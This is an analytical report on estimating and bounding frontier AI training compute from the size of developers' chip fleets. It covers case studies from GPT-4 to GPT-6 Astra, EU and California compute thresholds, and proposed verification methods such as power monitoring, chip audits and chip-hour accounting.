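| GPT-4o's base and as much reinforcement learning | 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 |
| GPT-4o's base and very little reinforcement learning | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 66 |

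The top row is close to a minimum if Epoch is right that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. The factor therefore rose from about 3 to at least 10, and probably to a few tens.

The rise exaggerates how few chips OpenAI used. GPT-4o was pre-trained before May 2024, when the fleet was much smaller. A fleet of 100,000 H100e running for 90 days would overstate 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by a factor of only 8. Another 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation would occupy about 99,000 H100s for 90 days, or 12% of the mid-2025 fleet. The whole fleet would then overstate that stage's compute by a factor of 66, but its chip-hours by a factor of only about 8.

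OpenAI spent about 50% more on R&D compute in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and lists its training time as 100 days. At 40% utilisation, Google would have needed the equivalent of about 14,600 H100s running in 16-bit. This calculation is only partly circular, because Epoch's compute estimate combines benchmark scores with what is known about the hardware.

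The size of Google's fleet during the run is less certain. Epoch AI's estimates go back only to the end of 2024, when Google owned 1.36 million H100e, including 916,000 in TPUs. If the run took place around the middle of 2023, 18 months earlier, and the fleet tripled each year, Google had about 260,000 H100e at the time. The estimate is 480,000 if the fleet doubled each year, and 190,000 if it grew 3.7-fold each year, as it did in 2025.

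*Multi-Datacenter Training*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), describes Google's sites in enough detail for a rough check on the size of its TPU fleet. According to the report, Google had more than a gigawatt of liquid-cooled TPUs by September 2024. Epoch counts about 1,000 H100e per megawatt for Google's newer TPUs. At that rate, a gigawatt would be about a million H100e, close to Epoch's total for Google's TPUs at the end of that year. For 2023, the report describes more than 500 megawatts of capacity around Council Bluffs and Omaha, much of it for TPUs. If half of that capacity had held chips as efficient as the newer ones, this region alone would have had about 250,000 H100e. The region's figure would be lower with older TPUs, but Google's total would also include its other regions.

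With 260,000 H100e, the matched bound is 18 times Gemini's compute and the annual bound is 65 times. Across the three growth rates, the matched bound ranges from 13 to 33 times Gemini's compute.

Google had many other uses for these chips, and at the end of 2024 DeepMind could use about 31% of the compute Google owned. If the share was the same in mid-2023, Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 18% of DeepMind's chips, and a matched bound based on DeepMind's share would be between 5 and 6 times the run's compute. The distance between data centres probably didn't limit the run's size, since Google had already spread the run over several of them.

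### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI has the smallest factors. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, and in September 2026 it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. At the end of 2024, xAI could use only about 203,000 H100e (90% range 171,000 to 237,000). About 167,000 of them, or 82%, were in one data centre, Colossus 1.

Epoch grades its Grok 3 estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP "high-precision" and bases it on the training time, the available hardware and statements from xAI and its founder, Elon Musk. Doing that much computation in Grok 3's 90 days of training would take 150,000 H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit. But Colossus 1 had only 100,000 GPUs when it opened in September 2024, and the second 100,000 were not all running until about February 2025, the month xAI released the model. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, the first 100,000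 would do 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, well below the estimate. If the run used only those chips, they must have reached 60% of their 16-bit peak, above the typical 30% to 50%, or 30% of their 8-bit peak to match the estimate.

Grok 3 trained partly in 8-bit, ran unusually efficiently, used some of the second 100,000 chips, or took less compute than Epoch estimates. Using the whole end-of-year fleet, the matched factor is 1.4.

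Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. It started from what it knew about Grok 3's training and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up, relying on company statements that it describes as often vague. Epoch also estimates that the training cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but it derived both figures from the H100-hours, so they aren't independent evidence for that estimate.

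The FLOP and the H100-hours don't fit together easily:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (246 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 57%

That utilization is high for 16-bit training, especially if the run included much reinforcement learning. In 8-bit, it would be a more ordinary 29%. At 40% utilization in 16-bit, the same H100-hours would produce only 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so xAI's end-of-2024 fleet is slightly too small to use for the comparison. Colossus 1 had 200,000 GPUs from about February, and xAI had perhaps another 50,000 H100e at other sites. For 250,000 H100e over 90 days, the matched bound is 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.5 times the estimated compute. Using the end-of-2024 fleet would lower that ratio to 1.25. The length of the run is also uncertain. If it lasted 150 days, the ratio for 250,000 H100e would be about 2.6.

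This tightness is partly circular, because outsiders inferred the compute of both models largely from Colossus, which was most of xAI's fleet. The high implied utilisation lowers the factor further. Grok 4 used about 46% of the chip-hours that 250,000 H100s can supply in 90 days, a factor of 2.2.

Some of it is probably real, though. SpaceX's share prospectus lists total AI research spending of $1.2 billion in 2024, including research for the social network X. That is less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute alone. With that budget, xAI could do a run of this size only by committing a large part of its chips. It also had a much smaller business to serve than OpenAI and no equivalent of Google's search or advertising. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

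The prospectus also provides a check on the annual factor that doesn't rely on a chip count. In 2025, SpaceX's GPU depreciation rose by about $1.7 billion, and its spending on infrastructure and cloud computing for AI rose by another $1.8 billion. Grok 4's $490 million is 14% of that $3.5 billion. Because the $3.5 billion is only the increase over 2024, the full year's compute cost at least seven times as much as the run. The annual bound on 250,000 H100e is about 6 times the run's compute, which is reasonably close given how much the fleet grew that year. The check can't confirm the run's cost, which still comes from Epoch's H100-hours.

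A small fleet makes some claims easier to judge. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP but calls them dubious, since other estimates were closer to 10²⁶. A run of 10²⁷ would exceed the 90-day bound on 250,000 H100e by 30%, so it would have required 8-bit training, higher utilisation or a longer run.

### GPT-6 Astra and the other models of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that training it was the company's largest run yet, using more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman told Stratechery that it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs but gave no details of the model's size or design.

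Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips were Grace Blackwells. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) treats his figure of roughly 100,000 as a count of GPUs in its headline but as a count of server racks in its text. The headline must be right, because each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs and need about 15 gigawatts.

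At Epoch AI's rate of 2.53 H100e per chip, 100,000 GB200 GPUs come to about 253,000 H100e, a quarter of the 1.02 million that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates for the site in November 2026. Epoch expects OpenAI's whole fleet to at least triple over 2026, from 1.74 million H100e. If it triples, OpenAI had about 2.3 million in April and 3.0 million by the middle of the year. The run would then have used 8% to 11% of the fleet, for a matched factor of 9 to 12. The factor would be lower if the run used many more than 100,000 GPUs, and higher if that many took part for only some of the time.

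These figures aren't enough for a sound estimate of Astra's compute. *GPT 6*, an unofficial page that tracks the model, puts the pre-training between about January and July 2026. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 GPUs would have done 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit training, or 3.1 × 10²⁷ in 180 days of 8-bit training. Both figures are higher than Grok 4's estimate, so Astra may well be the larger run, but the range is based only on the hardware. OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising the training, and whether their compute counts depends on how training compute is defined.

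Huang mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next. If they are the same kind of chip and OpenAI used them all in one run, that run would use about a million H100e. OpenAI would have 5.2 million H100e at the end of 2026 after threefold growth, so the factor would fall to about 5.

There also seems to be no sound public estimate for the other leading models of 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. Grok 4 is therefore still the most recent frontier run with a usable FLOP estimate, though that estimate is weak.

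### Tight and loose cases

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is a useful comparison because its compute is estimated from its training cost. Comments from Anthropic suggest that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI infers 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch separately used Anthropic's cloud bill to estimate the company's fleet at the end of 2024, which was about 209,000 H100e. The matched bound over 90 days is 19 times the run's compute. That ratio is more than ten times Grok 3's, although Anthropic and xAI had almost exactly the same number of H100e that winter.

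In the table, ranges in parentheses reflect the alternatives discussed for each model and don't include every source of error.

| Model | What the estimate rests on | Compute (FLOP) | Fleet (H100e) | Annual factor | Matched factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Leaked cluster size and duration | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 13,000–24,000 | 8–14 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Benchmarks and hardware | 5 × 10²⁵ | 260,000 | 65 (47–120) | 18 (13–33) |
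| GPT-4.5 | Cluster size and duration | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 | 9.5 (5–16) | 3 (2–5) |
| Grok 3 | Cluster, duration and company statements | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 203,000 | 5.5 (4.6–6.4) | 1.4 (1.1–1.6) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Cost | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 209,000 | 77 (26–240) | 19 (6–58) |
| Grok 4 | Scaled up from Grok 3 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 250,000 | 6 (5–8) | 1.5 (1.2–2.6) |
| GPT-5 | Assumed base model and reinforcement learning | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 820,000 | 130 (39–270) | 33 (10–66) |
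| GPT-6 Astra | Number of GPUs only | unknown | 2.3–3.0 million | unknown | 9–12 |

The factor is small when a developer has few other uses for its chips and puts its largest available cluster into one big pre-training run, as xAI did with Grok 3 and OpenAI apparently did with GPT-4. It grows when the fleet also serves many users or another business. It also depends on which model the developer chooses to train. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while OpenAI's fleet grew far more than that.

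The type of evidence may also explain part of the pattern. Every matched factor below 6 in the table comes from a run whose compute outsiders estimated from its cluster. The estimates that rest at least partly on benchmarks or cost give 18 or more, as do the published operation counts for Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Behemoth. DeepSeek-V3 is slightly lower, at 16 in the central case. GPT-4.5 has estimates of both kinds, and its factor is 3 with the cluster estimate and 13 with the other. These few cases can't separate the two explanations, because developers with published counts, such as Meta, also have large businesses that compete for their chips. But no published operation count confirms that a developer has ever put half of its chips into a single model.

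## What a fleet limit can show about a reported training figure

Some developers use most of their chips for their largest training run, while others use only a few percent, so no standard correction can turn a fleet limit into an estimate of a particular run. But if a developer reports more compute than its chips could have performed, either the reported figure is wrong or the chip count is incomplete. If the figure is far below the limit, the comparison neither confirms nor refutes it.

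A reported figure above the standard bound needs checking, because a real run can exceed the bound's assumptions. Suppose a company with 50,000 H100s reports 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, its chips could have done 1.5 × 10²⁶ in 16-bit arithmetic, so the report looks false. But they could have done 3.1 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit, so the figure is possible. A longer run could also explain it. Only a figure above 7.7 × 10²⁶, the full 8-bit peak for 90 days, would be physically impossible in that time. A small excess means little, because the European Commission allows developers a 30% error margin in their estimates.

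If the excess remains after these checks, the analyst may have missed some chips, such as rented or smuggled ones, or another company may have trained the base model. The test is then more useful for finding gaps in the inventory than for judging the report.

According to Erben and colleagues, regulators' two main concerns are that developers will report too little compute or won't declare a model at all. A fleet bound is poor at catching either. Suppose a company with a million H100s trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP but reports 9 × 10²⁵. The 90-day bound is 15 times the true figure and 34 times the false one. Honest developers' reports have given ratios near both values, so the comparison gives no reason to doubt the false figure.

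### The smallest fleet that could cross a legal threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". A developer that releases such a model must publish a transparency report. If the developer and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, the developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

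Dividing each threshold by what one H100 can do gives the smallest fleet that could reach it:

| Assumptions | H100s for 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | H100s for 10²⁶ FLOP (California) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| 90 days, 8-bit, 40% | 1,620 | 16,200 |
| Nine months, 16-bit, 40% | 1,080 | 10,800 |
| Nine months, 8-bit, 40% | 540 | 5,400 |
| One year, 8-bit, full peak speed | 160 | 1,600 |

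The top row describes an ordinary run. An analyst who wants to rule out that a company reached the EU threshold should use a lower row, because the company may train for longer or in 8-bit. A company with fewer than 540 H100s could not reach the threshold even in nine months of 8-bit training at 40% utilisation, and one with fewer than 160 could not reach it in a year under any conditions.

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s is between the first two rows. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could do 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit or 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 8-bit. The number of chips alone therefore can't rule out a run above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the run that produced DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of that amount.

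A small fleet can show that a company stayed below a compute threshold only if the count includes rented chips. At $2 an hour, enough H100 time for 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, costs about $14 million, and enough for 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. A company that owns no chips could therefore cross the EU threshold on a moderate budget.

For the fleet limit to bound a model's total training compute, the company must also have trained the model from scratch. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train any existing parameters that a developer builds on, so a company with a few hundred chips could fine-tune a very large open model and release one whose total is above the threshold. The fleet limit would cover only the compute the company added. (Separate rules decide when a company that modifies a model takes on the original developer's duties.)

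Finally, the time window has to cover later training, because California's total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run. A company with 10,000 H100s can do only 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, but if it kept training the same model at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP after about 293 days. At 5% utilisation, a plausible rate for reinforcement learning, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than six years.

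### A company with a million chips

For the largest developers, the fleet limit is almost useless for checking whether a training run crossed a compute threshold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI lab each had roughly a million H100 equivalents or more at the end of 2025. A million H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit can do 10²⁵ FLOP in seven hours and 10²⁶ FLOP, the California threshold, in just under three days. Over a year they can do 125 times the California threshold.

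A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 0.8% of that company's chip-hours for the year. To prove from chip-hours alone that it did no such run, the company would have to account for more than 99.2% of them, or more than 99.92% for a run at the EU threshold.

A company's claim that a training run stayed below a threshold can be true even if the company owns a large fleet. Pre-training Llama 4 Maverick took less than a quarter of the EU threshold, although Meta owned about 829,000 H100e. The evidence for this came from the model's published size and training data, and could not have come from the size of Meta's fleet.

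### What a company probably did and what it could do

An analyst may want to know how much compute a company probably used for a training run, or how much it could have used if it had moved its chips to that run. The share of a fleet used for past runs is evidence only for the probable figure, because it reflects choices that a company can change.

An analyst can estimate the probable compute of a company's largest run by dividing the company's annual bound by the annual overstatement factors of other developers' models. These factors range from 5.5 to 200 for the ten leading models with a usable estimate. A company with a million H100s all year would then have a largest run of between 6 × 10²⁵ and 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The run would exceed the EU threshold under all ten factors and California's under eight. The result is only a rough guide because the sample is small and most of these developers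 had far fewer than a million chips at the time.

Shares are better suited to forecasts about the whole industry, where errors for individual companies can partly cancel out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from a range of 5% to 50% for the largest model's share of training compute, based on past years such as 2020, when GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the total in its data. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). The assumed shares are probably too high, given the spending data.

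The full fleet bound is misleading when read as an estimate. For Meta's fleet at the end of 2024, the annual bound is about 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta released that year, used less than four times the threshold. Someone who estimated Meta's largest run from the bound would have wrongly thought the reported figure was far too low.

But a regulator deciding which companies to exempt from scrutiny should keep the loose bound. If it reduced every annual bound to 6%, the share of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending that went to its largest run, the bound for a company with 100,000 H100s would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator would then conclude that the company could not reach California's threshold, even though the same chips could do four times that much computation in a single 90-day run.

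xAI shows that a developer can depart this far from the usual share. Taking 6% of the annual bound on its fleet at the end of 2024 gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. A published correction would also tell developers how large a run they could do without attracting attention. The loose bound fails in a safer way, since its main cost is that regulators look at some companies that did nothing large.

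### Records that narrow the bound

An analyst with better records can replace the formula's generous assumptions one at a time. The table uses the invented company from the first section, in the version where it had only 600,000 of its million H100s during the run. It also assumes that the company rented out 100,000 of those chips and that its largest site held 150,000.

| Record added | Term of the formula | Calculation | Limit on the run (FLOP) |
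|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end chip count only | – | 1,000,000 chips for a year | 1.25 × 10²⁸ |
| Dated installation records | Chips | 600,000 for a year | 7.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Rental contracts | Chips | 500,000 for a year | 6.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Power use over time | Seconds | 500,000 for 90 days | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Capacity per site | Chips | 150,000 for 90 days | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Job-scheduling records | Chips, seconds and utilisation | 100,000 for 73 days | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

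Every row except the last gives only an upper limit on the run's compute. If the company had reported 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only the job records would have contradicted it, because they show what the chips did. Most clusters use a scheduling program to assign chips to jobs, and its logs list which chips each job had and for how long. The analyst also needs the training speed from the job's own logs to work out utilisation.

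Capacity per site is the least reliable row because developers already train across several sites. A site's capacity limits the run's compute only if network records rule out training across sites.

A large company's yearly electricity total is not much help in checking a single training run, because the run may be a tiny share of it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or roughly 100 gigawatt-hours at 1,450 watts per chip. That is less than 1% of the 12,700 gigawatt-hours a million H100s would use in a year. Energy figures for a single model are more useful. Erben and colleagues point out that the AI Act already requires developers to document them, so a regulator could convert the energy into chip-hours and compare the result with the reported FLOP. A mismatch would still need explaining, because a run with a lot of reinforcement learning uses more energy per FLOP.

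Working out the peak speed per chip requires a list of chip models and the number format used in each job. If a run's format is unknown, its peak speed per chip remains uncertain by a factor of two, even with a complete chip inventory.

### What the verification proposals ask for

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give inspectors such records. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) separates two tasks that any inspection system has to combine: finding every chip that could train a model (completeness) and checking that known chips do what their owner declared (correctness). A fleet bound depends entirely on completeness.

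Parshall's own method is to search the electricity grid for hidden chips. Its smallest target is a group of 16 H100s, the largest that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, roughly 20 times as much as the average American household. Most businesses use far less at night, so a group on its own meter would stand out. The extra load would not be noticeable on a large factory's meter, so inspectors would have to visit sites that might be hiding chips.

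Parshall calculates that a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 20,000 H100s for two years. The fleet formula gives the same number for 8-bit training at 40% utilisation, and 40,000 for 16-bit. Only around fifty industrial sites in the United States draw enough power to hide 20,000 H100s. The two-year limit comes from the formula for the longest useful run, assuming a treaty slows progress in chips and algorithms. Slower progress makes long runs more worthwhile, so under such a treaty it would be harder than it is today to rule out a large training run on a small fleet. For example, 200 H100s could reach the EU threshold in two years of 8-bit training.

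In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that auditors check declared chips by comparing serial numbers at a data centre with the owner's inventory. In a 2026 criminal case, US prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro shipped servers to China illegally and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines work, as well as compare serial numbers. They also note that export filings record cumulative shipments, which can differ from what is at a site today.

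Avellar and Grunewald's "compute provisioning audits" would narrow the bound further. An auditor would use a cloud company's allocation logs, bills and usage data to add up the FLOP it supplied to each customer. A customer could evade the audit by spreading its work over several cloud companies, so those companies would have to share information. The audits are meant for possible future limits on cloud sales. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud.

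Erben and colleagues discuss a similar use of cloud data for the EU, and a simpler check in which the developer calculates its compute twice, once from its hardware and once from the model's parameters and data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so they would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. This check would catch careless errors more easily than deliberate misreporting. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but reported 9 × 10²⁴ by one method would stay well within the tenfold margin, and one that falsified the inputs to both calculations could make the results agree.

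They also suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters, based on public information, reporting duties or their own monitoring. One model for the reporting duties is a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. It required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit. At 40% utilisation, a cluster that size could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. A cluster a third that size could reach it within 90 days, and its owner would not have had to report it.

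Scher and Thiergart would like to exempt sites too small for a large run, but they warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together. They suggest, among other remedies, limiting the data flowing in and out of small groups of chips, for example 128, so that the chips can serve users but can't exchange gradients with other groups. Google DeepMind's later tests of training over slow links make a safe limit harder to set.

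#### Sensors outside the chips

Other proposals don't rely on the operator's logs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that uses a power meter at the entrance to a data centre. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that inference lacks. In simulations where operators did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

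An operator could blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each update. The best version of this trick hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training with the trick needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. The method has not yet been tested on measurements from a real data centre, and other machines with a regular cycle can cause false alarms. The method would supply dates and durations for the formula, but not a FLOP count.

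*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) puts the sensor on the cable that feeds a single GPU. A model trained only on examples of permitted work detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference jobs, typically within three seconds, but it also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a million GPUs would produce more than 100,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. The method fails without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the examples of permitted work.

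*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs match the recorded traffic. The proposal leaves undeclared chips to other methods.

#### Accounting for chip-hours

Baker and colleagues come closest to turning the fleet bound around. In one of their options, inspectors count the hours for which chips were active and then work out how many of those hours the declared jobs should have taken:

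**chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)**

Any chip-hours that the declared jobs don't account for could have gone to a secret run. Inspectors have to assume high utilisation, because otherwise an operator could run its declared jobs more efficiently than expected and use the spare hours for something else. But an honest operator that falls short of the assumed utilisation can't explain all its hours. If inspectors assume 50% and the operator achieves 35%, its declared jobs account for only 70% of the hours it used.

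This matters more for larger fleets. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, the unexplained 30% of a year could produce 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s, which is below California's threshold, and 3.7 × 10²⁷ on a million, which is enough for 37 runs at the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilisation on what similar jobs achieve in practice, helping operators reach that level, and checking each job's power pattern. They acknowledge that the utilisation estimate could still be substantially wrong, since utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, and no simple measurement from outside a chip reveals it.
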